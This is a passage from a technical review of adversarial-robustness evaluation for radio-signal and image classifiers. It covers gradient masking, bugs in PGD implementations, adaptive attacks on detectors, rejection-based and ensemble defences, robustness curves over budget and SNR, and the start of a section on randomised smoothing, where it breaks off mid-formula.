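| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a gradient-distorting output layer | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
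| Extra class for rejected inputs | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The paper's text gives the repaired JPEG result as 0.01%, but its table gives it as the fraction 0.01, or 1%. With 100 images, any accuracy above zero must be at least 1%.

The fixes were often simple. The original evaluation of the diverse ensemble used ten PGD steps, and increasing this to 100 reduced accuracy to zero. For the detector and the rejection class, the original PGD multiplied its step size by the raw gradient, which was so small that the input hardly changed. Using only the gradient's sign and taking more steps fixed most of the problem, although the attack on the rejection class also had to avoid producing inputs that the model would assign to that class.

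Running both versions of APGD would have revealed almost all of the weakness in four of the seven defences. For the other three, the lower of the two accuracies was still 28% (k-winners-take-all), 12% (random transformations) and 51% (JPEG). These defences had noisy, random or non-differentiable steps, which cause problems for the attack that changing its loss cannot fix.

The indicators do not flag every model. None turned on for an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy or an adversarially trained one with 48%. However, Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences that others had already broken, so their results show that the indicators detect known mistakes, but not how often they would detect a new one. The rejection-class defence is the exception, since nobody had previously reported a fault in its evaluation.

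They also ran APGD on six strong image models and called all six evaluations unreliable because the attack sometimes failed even with no perturbation budget to limit it. This conclusion is doubtful because Gomes tested three of the same published defences with unlimited PGD and reduced all three to 0% accuracy. APGD normally sets its step size from the budget, so if the limit was removed without choosing larger steps, the steps may have been too small for the attack to succeed. If so, the indicator detected a fault in the unlimited test, not in the original evaluation.

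### The keyword-spotting test

Pintor and colleagues ran one audio test, using recordings of four spoken commands, "up", "down", "left" and "right". They converted each recording to a spectrogram and trained a convolutional network that reached 99% accuracy. They then attacked the spectrograms with 200 steps of PGD, using a step size of 5 and an L2 budget of 50.

The researchers converted each perturbed spectrogram into an audio waveform with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which estimates the missing phase. They then computed a new spectrogram from that waveform for the network, because the conversion could have removed the perturbation. Accuracy was still 0%, no indicator turned on, and Pintor and colleagues report that people could still recognise the words perfectly.

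The indicators needed no changes for audio, but the test was easy because the network had no defence and the attack succeeded completely, leaving no failure to detect. A harder test would be to add a quantiser or random noise before the network and check whether the right indicator turns on. The budget of 50 is in spectrogram units, which do not convert to a fixed loudness.

The indicators did reveal faults in another non-image test, on a Windows malware detector. An output function was blocking gradients, and the attack had discarded successful perturbations for 12% of the files.

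### Libraries that discard successful perturbations

Pintor and colleagues found this last fault in the PGD implementations of four popular libraries (CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6). Each returned the last point of the search instead of the best one. Against k-winners-take-all, PGD found but discarded a successful attack on 23% of the images. Keeping these successes would alone have lowered the reported accuracy from 67% to about 44%.

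It is unclear whether later releases of the four libraries have corrected PGD. In 2026, the code for APGD in Torchattacks saved misclassified points along the way, but APGD is a separate function, so this does not show whether PGD was corrected. Evaluators should therefore test their installed version. They can record every point in a run, classify each one, and compare the result with what the library returns. SecML-Torch's *PGD Attack with TensorBoard Tracking* describes a tool that records values such as the loss for each input at every step.

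An attack that returns the point with the highest loss can still miss a misclassified point, because a correctly classified point can have a higher loss. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0 give an error with a cross-entropy loss of 0.80, while probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give a correct answer with a loss of 0.92. The code should therefore save misclassified points first and use the loss only to choose among them. If the defence is randomised, the evaluator should also retest the saved point with new random choices, because the first success may have been luck.

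Torchattacks may have another fault that affects radio work. In July 2025 Ecosyste.ms, an index of software issues, listed an open user report that the library's L2 version of PGD chose random starting points incorrectly. The report does not prove the fault exists, but evaluators can check by measuring the norms of the starting points.

### What a clean set of checks leaves open

Passing every check rules out the faults that the checks can detect. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that a more powerful attack may still lower the model's accuracy, just as software that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

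Feature Scatter, one of the published defences in Gomes's study, shows how large the remaining error can be. It scored 87.0% on clean images and 67.5% under PGD at 8/255. Its accuracy under PGD fell to 61.5% when the budget doubled and to 0% when the budget was unlimited. It scored 67.0% under the black-box attack SPSA, almost the same as under PGD. None of these results clearly breaks the rules above, yet AutoAttack reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 39.0%.

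A weaker warning sign was that this model lost only 6 points under PGD when the budget was doubled, whereas nine of the other ten published defences lost between 26 and 34. The remaining defence lost only 3.5 points, and it also fell to 39.0% under AutoAttack.

Gomes proposes using cosine similarity to measure how closely the directions of the FGSM and PGD perturbations match. A value near 1 means the first gradient was close to the direction PGD ended up taking. At a perturbation size of 8/255, Feature Scatter scored 0.48, while the nine defences without signs of masking scored between 0.65 and 0.77. But undefended networks scored as low as 0.06, so a low value is suspicious only if the model also appears robust. Gomes adds that each architecture needs its own reference value.

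### Symptoms and next tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | Saturated output or non-differentiable step | Calculate the loss from the scores, then try BPDA |
| The loss changes when the same signal is classified again | Random defence | Fix the randomness and attack again, then average over random choices |
| Accuracy rises with the budget or exceeds clean accuracy | Misleading gradient or scaling error | Try PGD with another loss and measure the finished perturbations |
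| Accuracy rises with more steps | The code discards earlier successes | Classify and save every point in the run |
| The loss is still improving at the end | Too few steps, or steps that are too small | Double the number of steps and vary their size |
| The loss is flat but the attack fails | Steps that are too large, a loop or a flat region | Try smaller steps, new starting points and another loss |
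| A black-box attack succeeds where the white-box attack fails | Gradient masking | Start the white-box attack from the successful perturbation |
| The perturbation fools only the undefended model | The attack ignores part of the defence | Attack the complete system |
| Accuracy stays above zero without a budget | Faulty search | Replace the signal with one from another class |
| An ensemble does worse than one of its attacks | Different settings or lost successes | Recalculate from the saved outcome for each signal |

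## Attacking the whole defended system, not only the classifier

A receiver may filter a signal, remove noise from it, check it for signs of tampering and combine the outputs of several networks before it assigns a label. A harmful perturbation has to survive all of these steps, so an evaluator has to search for perturbations with every step in place. An adaptive attack is a search of this kind, designed with knowledge of how the defence works.

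### Why an attack on the bare classifier is a transfer attack

Suppose a pre-processor g cleans each signal x before it reaches a classifier f, so the defended system computes f(g(x)). A common test uses the gradients of f alone to compute a perturbation δ, passes x + δ through g, and counts how often the final label is still correct. This is a transfer attack with the undefended classifier as the substitute, even if the evaluator knows every weight in f.

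The error can be large even for a simple filter. Suppose g passes a quarter of the frequency band and removes the rest, and the loss gradient has equal power at all frequencies. If an attacker ignores the filter and spreads the perturbation over the whole band, the loss rises, to first order, by a quarter of what it would without the filter. It rises by half if the attacker puts all the power into the frequencies that g passes. The filter offers some protection, but testing it with an attack designed for the bare classifier overestimates how much.

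In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested an image defence that resembles this filter. The defence keeps only an image's largest frequency coefficients and rebuilds the image from them. Its inventors had computed perturbations on the classifier alone and claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the pre-processing in software that computes derivatives automatically and ran a standard attack through it. The median successful attack changed 14.8 pixels, about the same as for a network with no defence.

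### Thirteen defences retested

Athalye and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that attacks designed around a defence could reduce its accuracy to almost nothing. By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included some adaptive attack, compared with a third of them in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, most of which had passed their inventors' own adaptive tests, and got around all thirteen. These are three of the results, all for small photographs and a budget of about 8/255:

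| Defence | Original result | Result under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% accuracy |
| Ensemble based on error-correcting codes | 57% accuracy | under 5% accuracy |
| Detector based on how noise changes the scores | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |

The new attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the original failures to method, because authors often reused an attack that had broken an older defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences, and the group concludes that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated. A standard test such as AutoAttack therefore does not replace an attack designed for the defence.

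Temporal Dependency, one of the thirteen defences, protects speech recognition. The overview of the attacks lists four lessons for it: attacking the full defence, changing the objective, ensuring that a better score on the objective means a better attack, and trying different search methods. The same lessons apply to the defences that radio researchers use.

### Denoisers and filters

Linear filters, Fourier transforms and most neural-network denoisers have exact derivatives. The evaluator only has to implement them in the same software as the classifier and compute the gradient through both.

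Other steps have no useful derivative and need backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real pre-processor g but uses the derivative of a smooth substitute. At a signal x′, the exact gradient is J(x′)ᵀ ∇L(g(x′)), where J(x′) is the matrix of derivatives of g's outputs with respect to its inputs. If the substitute is the identity function, J becomes the identity matrix and the gradient becomes ∇L(g(x′)), which is taken at the signal the classifier receives. An attack on the bare classifier would use ∇L(x′), taken at the signal before pre-processing.

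Suppose a receiver rounds each sample to a multiple of 0.1, and raising a sample of 0.52 would increase the loss. The sample rounds to 0.5, and the derivative of the rounding step is zero there, so an ordinary gradient attack doesn't change it. BPDA passes the classifier's gradient through the rounding step unchanged, so the attack raises the sample. After two steps of 0.02, the sample is at 0.56, which rounds to 0.6.

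Athalye and colleagues found that also using the substitute in the forward pass made the attack either many times weaker or ineffective. BPDA tends to need more iterations than an attack that uses exact gradients, because its gradients are slightly wrong. The identity function is a poor substitute for a pre-processor that changes the signal a lot, such as one that decodes the symbols and generates a clean waveform from them. An evaluator could instead train a small network to imitate the pre-processor and use the network's derivatives.

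### Detectors

A detector gives the attacker a second condition to meet, because the signal must receive a wrong label and also avoid being flagged. Let z_k be the classifier's score for class k, and let d be the detector's score, which raises an alarm above a threshold τ. An attack can minimise

max( z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k , d − τ )

This quantity is negative exactly when both conditions hold. The two terms may have very different scales, so the evaluator may need to rescale one of them or try another objective.

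The third defence in the table above adds random noise to an input and checks whether the classifier's scores change more than they would for a clean image. It detects ordinary attacks easily because PGD pushes the classifier to abnormally high confidence in the wrong label, while C&W stops so close to the boundary that noise often changes the label back. Tramèr and colleagues instead perturbed the input until its scores matched those of a clean image from another class. With one source of noise, the detector caught 17% of these attacks. When the group also averaged over the noise while matching the scores, the detector caught none, which was below its false-alarm rate on clean images.

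The defence's inventors had already tried averaging over the noise, but most of their attacks still failed because they used the ordinary PGD objective.

### Neural rejection of radio signals

*Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence the group first published in 2021. The defence passes the values in the last feature layer of VT-CNN2 to a support vector machine (SVM), which scores each modulation by comparing the signal with stored training examples. If no modulation scores above a threshold, the receiver rejects the signal as adversarial. The group also trained the network with added noise and with labels softened to make it less confident.

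Their attacker knows the network, the SVM and the threshold. For each wrong modulation, the attack takes one gradient step through the network and the SVM together. It succeeds only if the system accepts the signal and gives it a wrong label. The table gives accuracy in percent for six modulations at an SNR of 10 dB, counting rejected attacks as correct.

| Modulation | Undefended, PNR −10 dB | Defended, PNR −10 dB | Undefended, PNR 0 dB | Defended, PNR 0 dB |
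|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 1.9 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| 8PSK | 1.2 | 54.4 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| BPSK | 64.4 | 65.5 | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| PAM4 | 86.3 | 82.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 |
| AM-SSB | 16.5 | 98.5 | 0.1 | 59.2 |
| AM-DSB | 61.0 | 85.9 | 21.0 | 61.3 |

The defence helped most modulations at −10 dB. At 0 dB, the system still accepted at least 93% of QPSK, 8PSK and BPSK signals with a wrong label, even though the attack took only one step.

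That step always uses the whole perturbation budget, which is a poor choice against a system that can reject inputs. As a perturbation grows along a straight line, the decision may change from the right label to a wrong one and then to rejection. A full-length step can skip the perturbation sizes that produce a wrong label, so the evaluator should also try smaller perturbations.

A later version of the defence combines rejection with adversarial training. In *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) tested it with PGD, again assuming an attacker who knows both the network and the SVM and computes the attack through both. At a PNR of −10 dB, its accuracy was about 12% higher than the earlier version's.

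PGD is a much better test than a single step, but its objective does not quite match the attacker's goal. The attack minimises the true class's score minus the highest wrong score, and uses the threshold only to decide when to stop. With a threshold of 0.2, a signal with a true score of −1.5 and a highest wrong score of −0.4 has an objective of −1.1, but the system rejects it. A signal with scores of 0.3 and 0.5 has an objective of −0.2, and the system accepts it with the wrong label. The search therefore ranks the failed attack higher. Replacing the true class's score with the larger of that score and the threshold would fix this, giving 0.6 for the failed attack and −0.2 for the successful one.

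The SVM may also mask gradients. Each stored example contributes a term proportional to exp(−γD²), where D is the distance between its features and those of the signal. With the hybrid defence's γ of 0.01, this factor is about 10⁻¹¹ at a distance of 50. If a perturbation moves a signal that far from every stored example, the system rejects it and the gradient is too small to guide the search back towards them. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing a clean signal that the system accepts as another modulation and perturbing the input to match that signal's features. The SVM's scores depend only on the features, so a close match produces nearly the same scores.

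In *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) tested rejection against a single perturbation computed from 50 signals. The attacker again knew the network, the SVM and the threshold. Over ten trials on 5,490 test signals, the defended system's accuracy at a PNR of 0 dB was almost 20% higher than the undefended network's.

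This attack can miss successful updates when the system can reject signals. It chooses the length of each update by repeatedly halving a search range, and it treats a rejection as a sign that the perturbation is too small. Suppose lengths between 1 and 1.5 produce an accepted wrong label, longer ones lead to rejection, and the search starts with a range of 0 to 4. The system rejects the midpoint, 2, so the search moves up to the range from 2 to 4 and never finds the lengths that work. Halving was sound for VT-CNN2 without a defence, because moving past the boundary usually leaves the label wrong. Testing a grid of lengths would show how often the search misses lengths that work against the defended system.

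### A detector attacked with and without knowledge of it

The hybrid-defence paper also retests a rival defence by Sahay, Love and Brinton. That defence combines an adversarially trained classifier with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and then reconstructs it. The receiver rejects signals that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. In the original test, the attacker knew the classifier but ignored the autoencoder.

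Zhang and colleagues rewrote the attack to target both the classifier and the detector. While the classifier still labels the signal correctly, each step raises its loss. Once the label is wrong, each step lowers the reconstruction error, until the signal passes the detector or the attack runs out of iterations. They report that the detector's accuracy under this attack was 10%, but they don't clearly state the perturbation power or give the detector's accuracy under the original attack.

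The detector was set to reject 10% of clean signals. If the 10% accuracy is the share of attacked signals that it rejected, the detector no longer distinguished attacked signals from clean ones.

### Ensembles over time and frequency

Sahay and colleagues' ensemble averages the output probabilities of eight networks, four trained on I/Q samples and four on their Fourier transforms. They tested it on four modulations at an SNR of 18 dB. They deliberately kept the defence unknown to the attacker, who computed perturbations on a separate VT-CNN2.

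Under a BIM attack on the I/Q samples at a PNR of 8 dB, VT-CNN2's accuracy was 22.2% and that of Sahay and colleagues' ensemble was 90.5%. An ordinary ensemble, whose members share one architecture and one representation, reached only 25.9%. Sahay and colleagues attribute their ensemble's advantage to the mismatch between its gradients and those of the attacker's model. If they are right, the 90.5% may be a poor guide to its accuracy against an attacker who uses the ensemble's own gradients.

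Some perturbations transferred well in the group's earlier tests on individual networks. On RML2018.01a, a 5 dB attack computed on the frequency-domain inputs of a convolutional network reduced that network's accuracy to 59.9% and its time-domain counterpart's to 64.0%.

The C&W tests are even weaker evidence. Sahay and colleagues raised the attack's confidence margin κ, which should help perturbations transfer. At κ = 50, the ensemble scored 99.3% on I/Q attacks, but VT-CNN2, the model they had used to compute the attack, still scored 94.1%. Because the attack mostly failed on VT-CNN2, it could not test the ensemble's robustness.

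An adaptive attack on this ensemble would compute one loss from all eight networks and pass the gradient back through the Fourier transform. It would average the networks' scores instead of their probabilities to avoid saturation. The evaluator would then check each perturbation against the ensemble's actual decision rule.

The attack on the error-correcting ensemble in the table above needed similar repairs. Tramèr and colleagues changed the loss and removed output functions that made the gradients numerically unstable. These changes reduced accuracy from 57% to below 20%. They then reduced it to below 5% by targeting each wrong label in turn, restarting the attack five times and keeping successes from intermediate steps.

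### Randomised defences

An attack on a randomised receiver should use expectation over transformation (EOT). The evaluator then tests the finished perturbation on new random choices and reports the average accuracy. Athalye and colleagues set the same limit on their white-box attacker, who knows the distribution of the random choices but cannot see them in advance.

Randomness can also cause errors without an attack. Tramèr and colleagues studied an image classifier that gave a wrong label 5 to 10% of the time when they submitted the same clean image repeatedly. If errors are independent and occur 5% of the time, an attacker who submits the image 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one error. For a transmitter-fingerprinting system that admits a device after one accepted packet, the evaluator should therefore also report the chance of at least one error across all the attempts the system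 allows.

### A defence guided by explanations

*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* describes a defence called SHAP-AFT. A detection network labels each signal as clean or attacked, and signals labelled clean go to the ordinary classifier. For signals labelled attacked, the defence uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributes to an output, to find the sample positions that most mislead the classifier. It removes those positions and passes the remaining samples to a classifier fine-tuned on attacked signals.

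At the largest budget, 0.1, SHAP-AFT improved accuracy over the undefended network by about 25% under FGSM, 51% under BIM and 34% under PGD. The SHAP-AFT paper does not state whether the attacker knew about the defence, and it describes no attack on the detector and fine-tuned classifier together. The defender, however, has 330 labelled signals altered by the same attack as the signals to be classified.

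The PGD test is also weaker than its budget suggests. It starts from a random perturbation of at most 0.3 times the budget and takes ten gradient steps of 0.001. At a budget of 0.1, it can change a value by at most 0.04, and only 0.01 of that comes from the gradient steps. This 0.01 is the same at all four budgets, so raising the budget mainly adds random noise.

An attacker who knew the defence could avoid detection and fool the ordinary classifier, which has no other protection. Alternatively, the attacker could accept detection and fool the fine-tuned classifier, while putting no power into the positions that the defence removes. Those positions are the same for every signal, so removing them is a fixed operation with an exact derivative. An adaptive test would run both attacks and count a signal as robust only if both failed.

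### Scoring a system that can reject signals

Zhang and colleagues count a rejection as an error if the signal is clean and as a success if it is perturbed. Each half of this rule is reasonable, but together they mean that a receiver that rejected everything would score 0% on clean signals and 100% under attack. The rule also makes accuracy jump as soon as the perturbation is larger than zero. They set the threshold to reject 10% of the clean signals that the system would otherwise classify correctly, and those same rejections count as successes once the signals are perturbed, even if the perturbation is too small to change any decision.

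Reporting all the outcomes at one threshold avoids the problem. These invented counts are for 1,000 clean signals and the same 1,000 signals under attack:

| Outcome | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with the right label | 800 | 150 |
| Rejected | 100 | 500 |
| Accepted with a wrong label | 100 | 350 |

Under the rule above, the error rate is 20% on clean signals and 35% on attacked ones. If a share q of all incoming signals is under attack, the total error rate is

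(1 − q) × 20% + q × 35%

Suppose the same receiver without a defence has error rates of 15% on clean signals and 95% on attacked ones. The defended receiver makes fewer errors overall only if more than 7.7% of signals are under attack. Below that share, the defence adds more errors through false rejections than it prevents by stopping attacks. An operator who considers a missed attack worse than a false rejection can give missed attacks more weight.

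Whether a rejection counts as a success for the defender also depends on what the attacker wants. If an access point rejects a forged packet, the defense has succeeded. In Zhang and colleagues' military scenario, the attacker is a sender who wants to hide the modulation, and a rejected signal still leaves the modulation unknown. They argue that rejection is useful because it saves the receiver from wasting effort on decoding. But if the receiver's purpose is to identify the modulation, only the 150 correct labels count, and accuracy under attack is 15%.

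An attacker may want the system to reject legitimate signals so that the receiver can't use them. Testing for this requires a separate attack that pushes every score below the threshold.

The hybrid defence's clean accuracy shows why it matters how rejections are counted. Zhang and colleagues report 75.5% without rejection and 78.7% with it. Counting rejections as errors cannot raise a classifier's accuracy, so either the SVM classified better than the network's own output layer or the 78.7% was calculated without counting all rejections as errors. Zhang and colleagues do not state which.

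### How much a radio attacker can know

Sahay and colleagues argue that attackers in wireless communications rarely know both the receiver's model and its input features, and that black-box attacks are more realistic. This is a fair objection to using white-box results to predict how well real attacks would work. In the neural-rejection work, the attacker is the sender and so knows the signal and its timing, but even this attacker would need separate information about the classifier.

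However, an attacker can often reproduce what the receiver keeps secret. The time-and-frequency ensemble's design and training datasets are public, so an attacker could train eight similar networks and attack their average without seeing the receiver's weights. Sahay and colleagues expect their ensemble to resist perturbations from other substitute models, but VT-CNN2 is the only substitute they tested.

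A limited-knowledge claim is legitimate if the paper states exactly what the attacker lacks and gives a good reason why the attacker could not obtain or imitate it. Weights trained on private recordings are a plausible secret, as are random choices that the receiver makes afresh for each signal. An attacker can guess that a system uses a common filter or a Fourier transform, so the presence of either is not a plausible secret.

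The evaluator should give the attacker everything except the stated secret, including a substitute for the complete defended system, trained on similar data. The result supports claims only about that attacker. A white-box result reported alongside it shows how much protection would remain if the secret leaked.

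## Reporting a curve over budgets, with certified lower bounds

Robust accuracy measured by attacking the complete system depends on the attack budget, and changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two models.

### How a single budget can mislead

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on the same five signals and finds the smallest perturbation that fools each model on each signal. The sizes below are perturbation-to-signal ratios (PSR) in decibels.

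| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 | Signal 4 | Signal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −30 | −28 | −12 | −11 | −10 |
| Model B | −22 | −21 | −20 | −19 | −18 |

A model still classifies a signal correctly if the budget is smaller than the value in the table. At −25 dB, model B gets all five signals right and model A gets three, so B leads 100% to 60%. At −15 dB, A still gets three right and B gets none, so A leads 60% to 0%. A robustness curve, which gives robust accuracy at every budget, contains both results:

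| Budget (PSR) | −35 dB | −25 dB | −20.5 dB | −15 dB | −11.5 dB | −9 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Model B | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy curves also cross in radio signal classification. Kim and colleagues retrained VT-CNN2 with ten noisy copies of each training signal and plotted accuracy against the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) at an SNR of 10 dB. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 gave more protection against small perturbations, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 gave more against large ones, so the ranking from a test at a single PNR would have depended on the PNR chosen.

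### The whole curve from one run

A minimum-norm attack returns a distance dᵢ for each signal, the size of the smallest successful perturbation it found. The curve follows directly:

ρ(ε) = share of signals with dᵢ > ε

Signals that the model misclassifies without an attack have a distance of zero. The evaluator runs the attack once per signal, sorts the distances and reads off the accuracy at any budget. To get a curve over PSR, the evaluator divides each distance by its signal's norm before sorting. The attack may miss a smaller perturbation, so dᵢ is an upper bound on the true minimum distance, and the measured curve is an upper bound on the true curve.

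A fixed-budget attack such as PGD can also produce distances if the evaluator searches over the budget. Cinà and colleagues double the budget after each failed attack and halve it after each success until they have one budget that fails and one that succeeds, then repeatedly test the midpoint. The benchmark allows 2,000 passes per image, so each of the ten tests gets about 200.

If the attack fails at 0.1 and succeeds at 0.2, the eight remaining tests of the binary search narrow the range to a width of 0.0004. That precision can be deceptive, because if the attack wrongly fails at 0.15 when 200 passes were too few, the search never tries anything below 0.15 again. A safer method runs the full attack on a fixed grid of budgets and counts a success at one budget as a success at every larger budget. This takes more computation, but one failed run does not affect the others.

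### Two radio searches along straight lines

Sadeghi and Larsson's minimum-norm attack on VT-CNN2 bisects along 11 fixed directions, up to a maximum length. If no length it tries along a direction changes the label, it records the maximum for that direction. An evaluator who builds a curve from these distances should mark signals whose label never changed in any direction as "not fooled up to the maximum" and end the curve at that length.

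*Golden Ratio Search* (Sadhukhan, Shankar and Kalyani, 2024) changed one step of the attack, testing the point 61.8% of the way along the remaining range instead of the midpoint. A failure then removes 62% of the range, and a success removes 38%. Halving is faster on average if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, but the golden ratio is faster when most tests fail, which is probably common with 24 directions and a low maximum. On five networks trained on RadioML 2018.01A, at an SNR of 10 dB, the change cut the attack time by 12 to 21%. Accuracy under the two searches differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the change hardly affected the attack's strength.

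The comparison with other attacks is less reliable. On the binary network RBLResNet, accuracy was 47.5% under the golden-ratio search, 49.9% under FGSM and 61.7% under PGD. PGD should not do worse than FGSM, but here each of its ten steps was as large as the whole budget of 0.05. On another network, RMLResNet, accuracy was 17.1% under PGD and 28.0% under the search, with perturbations of about the same size, so the search missed some successful perturbations.

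Sadhukhan and colleagues also report the average perturbation size, relative to each signal's peak, as a measure of robustness. For RBLResNet it was 0.0357, almost the same as the 0.0358 for FGSM, which always uses the full budget. Almost half the signals were still correctly classified, so the search limit probably determined much of the 0.0357 average. A higher limit would have made the same network look more robust. The published pseudocode is also flawed because it returns the last length tested even if that length failed. Sadeghi and Larsson's version returns the upper end of the final range, which succeeded if any tested length did.

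Both attacks produce the distances needed for a full curve. Sadeghi and Larsson plotted one, but Sadhukhan and colleagues reported accuracy at a single limit.

### Combining minimum-norm attacks

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran a pool of minimum-norm attacks on photograph classifiers and kept the smallest distance any attack found for each image. The resulting curve, which they call the attack frontier, extends the per-input worst case to every budget.

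To score a single attack a, they use the optimality score of Cinà and colleagues, which compares areas under the curves. Let E be the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and let ρ(0) be the clean accuracy:

AUREC(a) = ∫₀ᴱ ρₐ(ε) dε

AOI(a) = [ρ(0)·E − AUREC(a)] / [ρ(0)·E − AUREC(frontier)]

A model that no attack could harm up to E would have an area of ρ(0)·E. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) is therefore the area that one attack removed, divided by the area that the whole pool removed. Even when the AOI is 1, the whole pool may have missed smaller perturbations.

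Scionis and colleagues used this index to build ensembles of attacks. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more computation to whichever attack raises the average AOI most per added query, where a query is one forward or backward pass. They chose the allocations on 17 defences and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The table gives the number of held-out defences on which the largest ensemble, with 12,000 queries per image, did at least as well as AutoAttack.

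| Norm | Over the whole curve (AOI) | At AutoAttack's usual budget |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The comparison over the whole curve is somewhat biased towards the ensemble. AutoAttack gives no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below a line, the line overstates the area and makes AutoAttack look weaker. The ensemble also used more computation than AutoAttack, which needed at most about 7,000 queries per image on these defences. However, an ensemble with only 4,000 queries still matched or beat AutoAttack's AOI on 12 of the 13 defences under L2.

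For ranking defences, Scionis and colleagues define a defence frontier by taking, for each image, the largest distance that any defence in the pool achieved. A defence's score is its share of the area under that frontier:

DOI(f) = AUREC(f) / AUREC(defence frontier)

This Defense Optimality Index (DOI) removes the need to pick one budget, but it can only supplement the curve because it still gives some budgets more weight than others. The area under a defence's curve equals its average distance, with misclassified clean inputs counted as zero, so large distances dominate. In the five-signal example, if every signal has a norm of 1, the areas are 0.184 for model A, 0.101 for model B and 0.204 for the frontier. The DOI is therefore 90% for A and 50% for B, yet an operator whose attackers cannot exceed −25 dB should still choose B. If the area were computed only up to −20 dB, B would have the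 larger area, at 0.094 compared with 0.074 for A.

Scionis and colleagues also recomputed AutoAttack's rankings at ten budgets. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five ranks. Some of this movement probably comes from extreme budgets, where the order depends on clean accuracy if the budget is tiny, or on a few images if almost every attack succeeds. The pool also mixed defences trained against different norms. But some reversals occur beyond the usual budget and involve large differences. At an L2 budget of 0.5, one defence scored 70.3% and another 58.9%, yet the second had a slightly higher DOI, 60.4% to 59.5%. Under L-infinity, the group saw only one pair of defences change order beyond the usual budget.

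All of this evidence comes from photographs. A radio version would need a public pool of defended signal classifiers, with some held out to test the ensemble. Researchers would have to replace the pixel range of 0 to 1 with the receiver's real limits, express distances as PSR and choose the attack allocations again. The attack pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients or contain non-differentiable steps. It would therefore also need adaptive and gradient-free attacks to test receivers with synchronisers or quantisers.

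### Accuracy over budget and SNR

Image benchmarks can plot accuracy against one variable. A radio classifier's accuracy also depends on how noisy the signal was before the attack, so its curve becomes a surface over budget and SNR. These invented figures show a small part of one:

| SNR | No attack | PSR −30 dB | PSR −20 dB | PSR −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 90% | 80% | 45% | 5% |
| 10 dB | 88% | 74% | 35% | 2% |
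| 0 dB | 70% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| −10 dB | 20% | 12% | 2% | 0% |

At a PSR of −20 dB, the average over the four rows is 23%, but for a receiver that works only at an SNR of 10 dB or above, the figure would be 35 to 45%. The average also depends on which noise levels the dataset contains. Half of the SNR labels in RadioML 2016.10a are below 0 dB, where a model may already make many errors without an attack. Including those signals lowers the average and makes a fragile model look more robust.

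Cells with the same PNR lie on a diagonal of the table, because PNR = PSR + SNR. When the perturbation is 10 dB below the noise (a PNR of −10 dB), accuracy is 80% at an SNR of 20 dB, 35% at 10 dB and 0% at 0 dB. Combining these results into one figure would hide the hundredfold rise in the perturbation's power relative to the signal as the SNR falls from 20 dB to 0 dB.

A clear plot has PSR on the horizontal axis and one line per SNR, each starting from its accuracy without an attack. Sadeghi and Larsson plotted three SNRs in a similar layout but used PNR on the axis, so the same horizontal position means a different PSR on each line. A plot of accuracy against SNR at one budget, as in the golden-ratio paper, cannot show curves that cross as the budget changes. The full grid of numbers lets readers draw either plot.

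Dividing perturbation size by the signal's peak can make robustness appear to rise with SNR. For the network LResNet, Sadhukhan and colleagues' average perturbation size rose from 0.0152 at 0 dB to 0.0336 at 20 dB, a factor of 2.2. Over the same range, the figure for FGSM rose by a factor of 1.5, although its budget was fixed. Noisier signals probably have higher peaks, which make the ratio smaller. Much of the apparent gain in robustness may therefore come from the normalisation.

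### Randomised smoothing and its certified radius

The curve from any attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate provides a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within a given radius changes the decision.

Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier f, but the certificate applies to a new classifier g built from it. The receiver adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every I and Q value, classifies the noisy signal with f, repeats this many times and outputs the most common label. If f returns that label with probability p, the certified L2 radius is

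R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

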